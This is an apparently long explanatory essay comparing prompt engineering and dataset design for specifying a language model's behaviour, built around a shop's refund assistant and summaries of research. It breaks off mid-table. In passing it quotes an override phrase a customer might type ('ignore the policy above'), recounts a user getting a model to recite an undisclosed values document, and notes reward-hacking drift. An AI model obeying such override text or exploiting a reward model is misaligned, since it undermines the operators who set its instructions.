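# Prompt engineering and dataset design as ways of specifying behaviour to language models

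## What it means to specify behaviour to a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People use prompt engineering and dataset design to convey what job they want it to do. Prompt engineering means writing, testing and revising the text the model receives each time it runs. Dataset design means choosing, writing, labelling and balancing examples for further training. Both produce a *specification*, which is whatever text, examples or judgements a person supplies to indicate the behaviour they want.

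An online shop might want an assistant that approves refund requests, refuses them, or escalates them to staff. The shop's manager could write down her policy and put it in front of every request, or she could have a model trained on two thousand old requests, each paired with the decision that staff made. Either way, she is trying to convey her idea of good behaviour to a model that lacks it.

### Weights, training and prompts

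The model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*, and the weights store what the model has learned. During *pretraining*, developers mostly have the model predict the next piece of a text, over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a *base model*, which has learned a lot about refunds in general but nothing about this shop.

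A *prompt* is the text that the model reads at run time: instructions, background, perhaps some examples, and the request. The *system prompt* is the part that a developer writes once and places before every conversation. Prompting does not change the model's weights. The model can still learn a task from the prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*, but the effect lasts only while the prompt is present.

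*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the training examples are *demonstrations*, each an input paired with the output that a person wants for it. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people, often through *preference comparisons* (judgements that one of two outputs to the same input is better), or from an automatic check, such as running code the model has written to test whether it works.

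### A task, a specification and a fitted model

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) provides the vocabulary for comparing these routes. It defines a *task* as a function *f* that maps inputs *x* to outputs *y*. In the shop, *x* is a refund request with its order details and *y* is one of the three decisions. The function belongs to a particular person, so two managers who disagree about scratched phones have two different tasks, even if both would describe the job as "handling refunds".

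The manager hands over a specification *s*, because handing over *f* itself would require a decision on every request anyone could ever send. A learning procedure turns *s* into a *fitted model*, written *f̂*(*s*), whose decisions she can compare with her own. Here, "learning procedure" includes both training on *s* and placing *s* in the prompt of a model whose weights never change.

A good specification is easy for a person to produce and tells the model a lot. Li and colleagues combine the two wishes into one quantity to minimise:

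$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s)\big]\;+\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(f,\hat f(s))\big]$$

The specification *s* comes out of an *elicitation policy*, the procedure for drawing it out of a person, such as asking for a paragraph or handing over a stack of cases to label. Users differ in their preferences *f*, and the same procedure can yield different specifications on different occasions, so each 𝔼 sign takes an average over the population of users and over the specifications they might produce. *C*(*s*) is the specification cost, the human time and mental effort that went into *s*; a crude measure would count the words typed. *A* is the disagreement between the person and the fitted model, for instance

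$$A(f,\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert,$$

the average distance between the two outputs over some population of inputs. The constants α and β set how much each term matters. (The 2023 text calls *A* a measure of "alignment" while minimising it, which read literally would favour models that agree with nobody. In the version that Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, *A* is explicitly a distance, and lower is better.)

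An example with invented numbers illustrates the formula. Each request scores 0 if the assistant decides as the manager would and 1 if it does not, so *A* is the error rate. Suppose a prompt takes her ten minutes to write and leaves an error rate of 12%, while labelling old cases takes four hours and brings it down to 5%. Labelling takes 230 more minutes and removes seven more percentage points of error, so it is worthwhile only if she would spend about 33 minutes to remove one point. She surely would if the assistant handled a thousand requests a day, but she might not if it handled ten a week.

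The formula treats a wrongful refusal and a needless escalation as equally bad unless someone defines the distance to weight them differently, and Li and colleagues accept that suitable definitions of *C* and *A* depend on the domain. In their experiments, they avoid choosing α and β by giving every participant five minutes and comparing the resulting agreement. The formula counts human effort but not computing power. It also assumes that *f* already exists in full before anyone asks about it, which is doubtful for refund requests. The manager may have no view on a blender that broke on day 31 of a 30-day return period until such a request arrives.

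### Two axes for sorting the methods

Li and colleagues then sort the existing ways of obtaining a specification along two axes, interactivity and flexibility. In a passive method, the person gives the whole specification at once, while in an interactive method each new question depends on the earlier answers. In example-based methods, the person labels cases, while free-form methods accept anything the person can put into words.

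Supervised learning is passive and example-based. The manager labels a batch of old requests, someone trains a model on the labels, and nobody asks her anything further. Active learning is also example-based, but interactive. She provides a pool of unlabelled requests, and an algorithm selects the one whose label would be most informative, which might well be the blender request. After she labels it, the algorithm selects another. Prompting is passive and free-form. She writes a description of the policy, and the model works from that.

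The remaining combination is interactive and free-form. Li and colleagues found no existing methods of this kind and proposed one in which a language model asks the user open-ended questions.

### The claim about complexity

The authors motivate their proposal by claiming in the introduction that "complex behaviors require an increasing amount of prompt engineering or dataset design". They say this is because natural language is imprecise and because models misunderstand, or generalise from accidental features of the prompt or the examples. For example, someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve, and a few sample articles would not settle whether they would also enjoy tennis satire. The authors use the term *task ambiguity* for cases like this, where more than one task fits the specification.

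The claim is plausible, but it is a motivation for the experiments, not a finding. The experiments compare ways of asking within a fixed five minutes. They do not gradually increase a task's difficulty to measure how the work grows, and the paper describes many real tasks in software design, law and medicine as more complex than the ones it studied. The claim also combines several premises that could be true or false independently.

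One premise is that people must provide more instructions or examples to specify more complex behaviour. A refund policy with forty conditions, for example, needs longer instructions than one with two, or more labelled cases to cover the combinations of conditions.

Models also follow a specification, or generalise from it, less faithfully as it grows. If a prompt lists forty conditions, the assistant might follow only thirty-five. If it is trained on old cases, it might learn to approve short, polite messages because the ones in those cases happened to be approved.

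The last premise is that people may be unable to supply the specification, however much time they have. Li and colleagues point to imperfect introspection, preferences that are hard to put into words, and edge cases that nobody foresees. One of their participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one that ended in .edu.

Developers' own accounts partly support this picture. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the public document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. On faithfulness, OpenAI acknowledges that no training process covers every case that arises in real use, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. On quantity, the evidence is mixed. The Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculation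 questions, and OpenAI reports that newer models learn this through reinforcement learning without the advice, so more capable models can evidently do without some instructions. But the company also argues that intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make between values, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and more widely used. These are a developer's judgements about its own product, unsupported by measurements, but the distinction seems right for the shop too. A better model may not need to be told that a furious customer can still have a valid claim, but it will always need to be told that the return period is 30 days.

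### Form and place

So far it has been natural to associate prompts with instructions and training with examples. The association breaks down quickly in practice.

If the manager pastes six old requests and their decisions into the prompt, she supplies examples without changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues classify this as supervised learning because the user provides labelled cases. They classify instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions better, as prompting. Their flexibility axis therefore sorts methods by what the person supplies. This is sensible for measuring the person's effort, but it doesn't show whether the information ends up in the prompt or in the weights.

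Developers can also use written instructions to train a model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced *context distillation*, in which a model without the prompt learns to match the predictions that the original model makes when given the prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) used this technique to train instructions and worked examples into the weights. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the model without the prompt write its own responses during training and corrects those responses.

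AI companies now routinely train models on written descriptions of the behaviour they want. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" for its model Claude, which describes the values and conduct the company wants. Claude uses the text to generate training material, including conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how Richard Weiss had earlier got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a values document that was not in its system prompt. The constitution runs to over 35,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times the length of the published system prompt. *SpecAlign* (2026) generates training data from a written specification at about four cents per example, so the manager could write a page of policy and get a fine-tuned model without a large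 company's budget and without labelling any cases.

A scoring rule is harder to classify. Suppose the manager writes a small program that gives one point when the assistant's decision respects the policy's limits on date and price, and subtracts five when it refunds an order that does not exist. Reinforcement learning then uses the program as its reward. She wrote a rule, but the model never reads it. It produces decisions, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to the scores. The rule reaches the model only as scores on individual cases, so it works as an example-based specification even though she wrote no examples.

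The information can reach the model as text or as examples, and in either form it can end up in the context (everything the model reads at run time) or in the weights.

| | In the context | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | The refund policy in the system prompt | Training documents that describe the policy |
| **Examples** | Six old requests and decisions in the prompt | Fine-tuning on two thousand old decisions; reinforcement learning on scored attempts |

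Place makes a difference even when the information stays the same. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models overall generalised more flexibly from information in context than from the same information through fine-tuning. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a formal account of what is at stake. They measure how many bits a body of data saves a model in predicting the right answer to a new query, and prove that in either place the expected saving is

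$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]=I(Q;Z)+\mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q\,\Vert\,p_0)-\mathrm{dec}.$$

*Q* is the answer to be predicted, and *Z* is the memory that the model builds from the data, either a temporary state computed from the prompt or a changed set of weights. *I*(*Q*;*Z*) is the information about the answer that this memory holds. The middle term, called prior repair, measures how far the model's default predictions before it sees the data (*p*<sub>0</sub>) are from the true overall distribution of answers (*P*\*<sub>*Q*</sub>). Even uninformative examples can help close that gap, for instance by showing the refund assistant that it should answer with one of three words rather than a paragraph. The last term, dec, is the loss when the model predicts less well than its memory would allow. The same equation holds for context and weights, so the better place for the data is whichever brings the model's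 predictions closer to the truth. The result concerns predicting outcomes and does not guarantee that an assistant will obey a rule it has read.

The form of a specification also matters when all of it is trained into the weights. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations of five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five fully, but so did control models that had never seen the documents. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. Part of that gain came from examples, since the documents included stories of models applying the two clauses. When the researchers replaced the stories with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank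 in both models.

Demonstrations and scored attempts also have different effects. In a further experiment, Baines and colleagues used cases in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice, so that only the earlier documents could favour one motive over the other. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after fine-tuning on demonstrations, but by 8% after reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may not match what leading companies do. Still, a manager who trains her assistant on a policy document should probably not rely on a clause about gift cards if none of her examples applies it.

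## How prompts specify behaviour, and the work they take

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a refund policy that a manager writes into the prompt can change the model's decisions only by changing the text the model uses to calculate its answer.

### From text to probabilities

The model splits the text it receives into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, called a *vector*. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with a step called *attention* that lets every position draw information from the positions before it. For example, the vector for "45 days" in a customer's message can take in information about the 30-day limit from the policy earlier in the text. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and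 repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, use this standard formula, which for a prompt *P*, a request *x* and an answer *y* of *n* tokens reads

$$\pi(y\mid P\oplus x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n+1}\pi\big(y_i\mid P\oplus x\oplus y_{1:i-1}\big).$$

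The sign ⊕ joins pieces of text, and the last factor is the probability of stopping. The weights determine the function π. The prompt appears only to the right of the bar, as part of the function's input.

Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp after 45 days. If the prompt only lists the three permitted decisions, the model might give "approve" a probability of 0.70. Adding "Refuse requests made more than 30 days after delivery" might cut that to 0.03 and raise "refuse" to 0.92. (The numbers are invented.)

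A sentence can have this effect because the model was pretrained on many kinds of text. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give the example of "I didn't enjoy the movie", which could be followed by a complaint about the acting, a label for its sentiment or a French translation. A prompt narrows the choice between these continuations.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat this as Bayesian inference. In a simplified form, a model that has learned many tasks τ predicts with

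$$p(y\mid P,x)=\sum_{\tau}p(y\mid \tau,x)\;p(\tau\mid P,x),$$

and the prompt works by shifting the second factor, the probability of each task. Instructions and worked examples both serve as evidence about the task. But if a task starts with a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, and Genewein and colleagues conclude that prompting has some limits that only a change of weights can overcome.

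### What goes into the context

In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) compared instructions alone with instructions plus worked examples on six tasks, from arithmetic to fact-checking, with 200 test questions each. Instructions alone averaged 74.5% accuracy. Adding between 100 and 300 fixed examples raised the average to about 77 or 78%. Picking the five most similar examples for each question from a pool of 300 raised it to 78.3%, so a few relevant examples did at least as well as hundreds of arbitrary ones.

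The benefit of including examples depended on the task. Retrieved examples raised accuracy on elementary maths from 54.5% to 66%, but on yes-or-no reading questions no set of examples beat instructions alone. Krazius and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but they compared only the best and second-best configurations on each task, so their tests don't show whether examples beat instructions alone. They also used only one model, the older GPT-4o-mini.

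Developers train language models to give the system prompt more authority than the customer's message, but the architecture does not enforce this difference. Petrov and colleagues point out that a *transformer* (the type of network behind most current language models) receives the system prompt, the customer's message and its own answer so far as one sequence. A customer can therefore try to get a refund by typing "ignore the policy above".

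The sequence now often contains much that neither of them wrote. An *agent* is a model run in a loop by a program that lets it call tools and adds each result to the sequence. A refund agent might receive the order record, the courier's tracking log, a few pages of the returns handbook and a summary of earlier messages. Coding agents read instruction files that programmers keep alongside the code. *Context engineering* means deciding what to include in the sequence and in what form.

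Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, argues that developers should treat prompts as software. On this view, developers manage templates, examples, the code that retrieves and formats documents, and the choice of model, because a change to any of them can change the output. A customer-support system may also use separate prompts for routing a request, answering it, choosing tools, checking safety and summarising. Developers might then do less writing and more checking. For example, if the program retrieves last year's handbook, the assistant may correctly apply last year's policy instead of the current one.

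### Writing and revising a prompt

A first prompt for the refund assistant could be as short as this:

> You decide refund requests for an online shop. Answer with one word: APPROVE, REFUSE or ESCALATE.
>
> Approve a request if the item is faulty and the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. Refuse requests made after 30 days. Escalate any request above £200.

A customer reports a dead blender on day 28. Nobody replies, and she writes again on day 33. The assistant refuses, because the message in front of it came after 30 days. The manager would have approved, so she adds a sentence:

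> Count the 30 days from delivery to the customer's first message about the fault, even if she writes again later.

The sentence only works if the assistant can see the first message, so somebody also has to change the program to include the customer's earlier messages. The assistant then approves the blender request. But the new sentence applies to every other request too. If a customer asked on day 5 why her blender was so loud, and it stopped working on day 60, it is unclear whether her first message was about the fault. The manager knows that the new prompt handles one request correctly, but not whether it has changed decisions she was already happy with. To find out, she would have to run a collection of old requests through it.

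She also has no sure way to find the best wording. Yu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length achieves a given score on a set of questions and answers is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. But this is a worst-case result, and she only needs a prompt that is good enough. People find such prompts by trial and error or with a program called a prompt optimiser.

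### What a prompt can reach

Revision only helps if some prompt would produce the wanted decision. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed a concept for this from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems. For a given text *x*<sub>0</sub>, the *reachable set* contains every output that some prompt can bring about:

$$R_k(x_0)=\{\,y:\text{some prompt of at most }k\text{ tokens makes the model continue }x_0\text{ with }y\,\}.$$

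Fine-tuning changes the model, and with it the reachable set. Prompting can only choose an output from within it.

Bhargava and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to find short prompts to place before passages from Wikipedia. In three models, the largest with 40 billion weights, prompts of up to ten tokens could produce the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time. They could produce a given token among the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four prompt tokens or fewer.

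Each of these prompts only had to produce one token after one passage. The manager needs a single prompt that gives the right decision on every request, which is much harder. Petrov and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by counting. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, and the prompt, the request and the answer are each one token long, there are *V*<sup>*V*</sup> ways to assign answers to requests but only *V* prompts, so almost all assignments have no prompt that produces them.

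The same counting argument applies to the shop. A thousand requests with three possible decisions each allow 3<sup>1000</sup> different policies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, giving each policy its own prompt requires prompts of at least 106 tokens. That minimum doubles for two thousand requests. Real policies have patterns, so a paragraph can cover thousands of requests. But when the manager's decisions follow no pattern, the prompt has to grow with the number of cases, and to that extent the claim that complex behaviour needs a longer specification follows from arithmetic.

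Who writes the prompts also matters. Bhargava's algorithm could use any string of tokens, including nonsense. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) instead sample prompts from a chosen distribution, which could be the kind people actually write, and estimate what a model produces in response. They call a model *controllable* on a set of outputs if every output in the set is reachable from every starting text.

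Their method gives a guarantee without any knowledge of the model's internals. For one starting text and *N* possible outputs, it needs

$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

samples to catch, with confidence 1 − δ, every output that occurs with a probability of at least *p*. With three refund decisions, 80 samples are enough to catch every decision that occurs at least 5% of the time, with 95% confidence. Cheng and colleagues found that language and image models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results varied a lot between models and tasks. A suitable prompt may well exist without being one that a person would think of.

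### What a prefix can and cannot change in attention

Petrov and colleagues studied the attention mechanism to find out which behaviours prompts cannot produce, because a count cannot identify them. They studied *prefixes*, which are vectors placed before the input at every layer. Training can set these vectors to any values. A text prompt is a restricted kind of prefix, because its vectors have to come from real tokens, so anything that no prefix can do is also impossible for a prompt.

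In an attention layer, position *i* gives position *j* a share of its attention, *A*<sub>*ij*</sub>, and the shares add up to one. Leaving out a scaling constant,

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(x_i^\top Hx_j)}{\sum_r\exp(x_i^\top Hx_r)},\qquad t_i=\sum_j A_{ij}W_Vx_j.$$

The *x* terms are the layer's input vectors, *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is its output at position *i*, and *H* and *W*<sub>*V*</sub> come from the model's weights. Now put a single prefix vector *s* at position 0. It adds one term to the sum in the denominator and leaves the numerators alone, so

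$$A'_{ij}=A_{ij}(1-A'_{i0}),\qquad t'_i=A'_{i0}W_Vs+(1-A'_{i0})\,t_i.$$

A prefix reduces the attention on every original position by the same fraction. Suppose one position gives 60% of its attention to "cracked", 30% to "Tuesday" and 10% to "phone". If a prefix takes half the attention, the shares become 30%, 15% and 5%, and "cracked" still gets twice as much as "Tuesday". The output moves towards the fixed vector *W*<sub>*V*</sub>*s*. A longer prefix can move the output in more directions, but it doesn't change the ratios either. Fine-tuning can change *H*, and therefore the ratios.

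Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order. It got 91% of sequences entirely right. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning all the weights raised its accuracy on the new task to 85%, while training a prefix left it at 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

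Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained another small model on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without indicating which task each sequence belonged to, so it picked among them at random. A prefix for one task raised accuracy on it from about 25% to at least 90%. In a deeper model, a prefix could combine two skills, sorting up and then adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it got only 1% on a new task that required counting how often each digit appeared. On the counting task in a related four-layer model, a 12-vector prefix got 0%, while a small fine-tuning update with the same number of adjustable values reached 92%.

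The result about ratios holds only if the layer's inputs stay the same, which is true only in the first layer. The prefix shifts that layer's output, which feeds the next layer, so a prompt can change which words later layers attend to. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. The prefix adds terms that each depend on one input position, but it can only rescale the term that links two positions, whereas fine-tuning can rewrite it. The analysis also assumes the prompt comes before the content, so it may not hold for instructions that follow the customer's message. The experiments used toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained ones.

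Later work has weakened the strongest readings of this result. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes can change attention patterns considerably, especially when they are long relative to the input, although they still performed badly. This is compatible with the equations, which only fix the ratios within one layer. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a proof that a pretrained transformer with suitable prefixes can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) show that even a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a wide class of functions, given the right vectors as a prompt.

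These proofs are less encouraging for the manager than they sound, because the prompts consist of freely chosen vectors, not words. Hsu and Lai in effect put the function in the prompt, which they build so that the network imitates a classical statistical method that predicts by averaging known data points, with more weight on nearby ones. Petrov and colleagues had already noted that a prefix can match fine-tuning if it holds a lookup table of all the answers, but anyone who had such a table would not need a learning algorithm.

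Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted in words to give every possible set of answers accurately if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the answers' length. They also prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer loses its influence as the answer goes on, and that an extremely long prompt leaves the question with little influence. They advise keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's.

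That advice seems too strong. The theorems apply beyond some length that depends on the model, and that length could be enormous for the models people use. The theorem about long prompts also assumes that the answer is longer than the question, while the refund assistant answers a whole message with one word. Its task is mostly comparing dates, reading complaints and applying rules, which current models have already learned to do. For a job like that, the manager is more likely to run into poor wording or a missing rule than a theoretical limit.

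### Wording and format

Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different decisions. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured this on 53 tasks by changing only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. Over ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, in Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem.

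These gaps are between the best and worst formats, so a typical change of format affects performance less. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, which makes it harder to learn a good style. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B outscored the other by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

Those models are now several generations old. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five recent ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, by writing the same content as headed lists, plain lines, prose and tables. No model followed instructions reliably better with headings and bullet points, and one open model did reliably better with plain text. With 160 rules in the prompt, moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message mattered at least as much as the format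 for four of the five models, though which place was better varied by model.

Eliav also asked the models to recall facts from a long invented encyclopedia. Accuracy stayed close to perfect in every format up to somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Past that range, format mattered a great deal, and at 128,000 tokens one model's accuracy differed by 48 percentage points between formats. The best format for one model could be the worst for another. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its tasks also differ from those of Sclar and colleagues, so the two sets of figures do not measure a trend. Still, they suggest that almost any tidy format will work for a short refund policy, but that an agent that reads hundreds of pages needs to be tested with the exact format it will use.

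### One good answer, or every future answer

How much work a prompt takes depends on who is writing it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint about a late parcel can read the draft, say it sounds too angry, and get another a minute later. She needs only one good answer and can recognise it. The shop's manager writes a prompt that has to work on requests the manager will never read. If that prompt contains a bad refund rule, the shop can lose money for weeks before anyone notices.

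Even the easier job is hard for many people. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, studied people without AI expertise trying to design prompts. According to Dingler's summary of the research, non-experts try changes as they occur to them, judge the results from a few anecdotes, and fail to build on their improvements. Difficulty in judging the output is only part of the explanation. Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, gave 120 beginning programmers problems at their level, and the students struggled to write and fix prompts even though a program checked whether the model's code was correct.

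Liang and colleagues (2024) studied twenty professional developers who write prompts for software. Dingler reports that the developers worked from mental models of the language model's behaviour, which they had built up by using it, and that even those who had written dozens of prompts did not develop reliable mental models. Fiannaca and Kulkarni (2023) note that prompts become difficult to read, understand and edit as they become more complex, and that existing tools gave prompt writers little help.

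If a developer cannot predict what a prompt will do, she has to test it. The obvious way is to collect some old requests, try out different wordings and keep the one that does best. The trouble is that the winning prompt may owe its score to quirks of those particular requests. Yu and colleagues give a bound on how misleading the score can be. With *N* test cases, a vocabulary of *T* + 1 tokens and prompts of up to *L* tokens, the success rate on the test cases differs from the true rate, with probability 1 − δ, by at most

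$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)}+\sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N}.$$

For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of about 100,000, a guarantee to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes roughly 945,000 test cases, more than any shop has. The number is so large because the bound allows for a search through every possible prompt, though the manager might try only twenty. If she sets aside requests that play no part in writing the prompt and tests the finished version on them once, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives the same guarantee with 185 cases. If she then rewrites the prompt to fix the failures, she needs fresh cases for the next test.

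### Whether better models need less prompting

There is a good case that prompting takes less skill than it used to. Newer models need less advice on how to work through a problem, as OpenAI found with hard calculations. The job title "prompt engineer", which companies advertised widely a few years ago, has become less common. Elaborate wording may not help much either. When Krazius and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite their instructions based on its mistakes, average accuracy was about 74%, no better than with the plain instructions they started with.

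Dingler accepts that people can learn to phrase prompts well, but argues that phrasing was never the main problem for businesses. Somebody still has to record what the prompt is supposed to do, test every change, keep old versions and watch for failures, including those that follow a model update. In May 2025, a single unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring a review of every change. An Air Canada support chatbot, whatever technology it ran on, made up a refund policy, and a tribunal made the airline pay for the mistake.

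Incidents show that such failures happen, but not how often, and software repositories offer somewhat broader evidence. Aljohani and Do, whose study Dingler cites, searched more than 93,000 files of code that calls language models. They looked for comments in which programmers admit to having left work unfinished. Problems involving prompts were the largest category of those specific to language models. The count misses any problem that the programmers had not noticed. Dingler suspects that most problems go unnoticed, because testing a prompt costs money each time while trying it out by hand is nearly free. If the refund system makes five model calls per request and the manager runs each of her 185 cases three times, checking one new sentence takes 2,775 calls.

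The reply seems right for developers but much less so for ordinary users. A better model can make up for clumsy phrasing, and someone who wants one good answer may need little else. The manager still has to check that the model applies her return period correctly.

This changes the earlier comparison between ten minutes of writing and four hours of labelling. The manager could only know that her prompt had a 12% error rate by testing it. At one minute per case, deciding the right answers for 185 test requests takes her about three hours. A fine-tuned model needs the same test, so fine-tuning takes about twice as long as prompting, instead of 24 times as long.

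## How training examples specify behaviour, and the work they take

When a manager labels old refund requests to train a model, a training algorithm uses her labels to adjust the model's weights. What the model learns from the labels depends on how the algorithm scores the model's answers against them.

### Learning from demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning, the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the demonstrated output. For a dataset *D* of inputs *x* and demonstrated outputs *y*, the algorithm minimises the loss

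$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_i \log \pi_\theta\big(y_i\mid x\oplus y_{1:i-1}\big).$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and the inner sum runs over the tokens of the output. Fine-tuning changes θ, whereas a prompt changes only the text to the right of the bar.

For the customer who wants to return a lamp after 45 days, suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.70, "refuse" 0.20 and "escalate" 0.10, and the manager's label is "refuse". The loss on this example is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each word, and the slope of the loss determines how strongly a training step pushes each score up or down. It pushes "refuse" up with a strength of 0.80, the difference between its probability and 1, and pushes "approve" and "escalate" down with strengths of 0.70 and 0.10. Once "refuse" reaches a probability of 0.95, the loss is only 0.05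 and the pushes are close to zero.

The algorithm can change those scores only by changing weights that the model also uses for other requests. As a result, the label on a request about a lamp can improve the decision about a kettle returned late, but it can also worsen the decision about a kettle returned on time.

### Learning from comparisons

Writing a good reply to a furious customer takes longer than labelling a decision. If the assistant will also send replies, the manager may find it easier to pick the better of two drafts than to write one.

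To train on such choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A separate network, the *reward model*, gives each draft *y* a number *r*(*x*,*y*), and the formula turns the gap between two drafts into the probability that a person prefers draft A to draft B:

$$P(y_A\succ y_B\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B))}}.$$

If the reward model gives a polite draft 1.5 and a curt one 0.5, the gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the polite draft. If the labeller prefers it, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If she prefers the curt one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes to narrow the gap nearly three times as strongly. Adding ten points to both rewards would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the rewards.

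The reward model then stands in for the labeller during reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

where π<sub>SFT</sub> is the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that model. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become twenty times more probable than before loses 0.3 points. Without the penalty, the language model could more easily drift into replies that score well with the reward model but that no labeller would like.

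### What each kind of example can express

A demonstration can contain something the model would never have written, such as the shop's new returns address, whereas a comparison only records which of the existing drafts the labeller prefers. If both drafts offer a refund for the 45-day-old lamp, she can choose the politer one but can't indicate that the refund should have been refused.

Comparisons show more clearly than demonstrations which faults matter. The supervised loss gives every token of a demonstrated reply the same weight, so it penalises a wrong amount of money no more than an equally improbable greeting. If a labeller compares a draft that has the right amount and a clumsy greeting with one that has the wrong amount and a charming greeting, her choice shows which fault is worse.

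This applies even to one-word decisions. The label "refuse" implies that refusing is better than approving or escalating, but doesn't rank the other two. The manager would rather deal with a needless escalation than a wrongful refund, and one comparison would record that preference but not its strength. The Bradley-Terry formula infers the size of a gap from how often people choose each side, so if every labeller prefers escalation to a wrongful £5 refund, and also to a wrongful £5,000 refund, their choices don't show which gap is larger. To specify how bad each mistake is, she would need something like the scoring rule that subtracts five points for refunding an order that does not exist.

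### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI combined the two kinds of example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a base model that could continue almost any text but often failed to do what people asked. The fine-tuned models, called InstructGPT, set the pattern for later chat assistants.

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI after a screening test, did the labelling. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test page. The contractors also wrote some themselves, because few people had sent instructions to the earlier GPT-3 models. The researchers built three datasets:

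| Dataset | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
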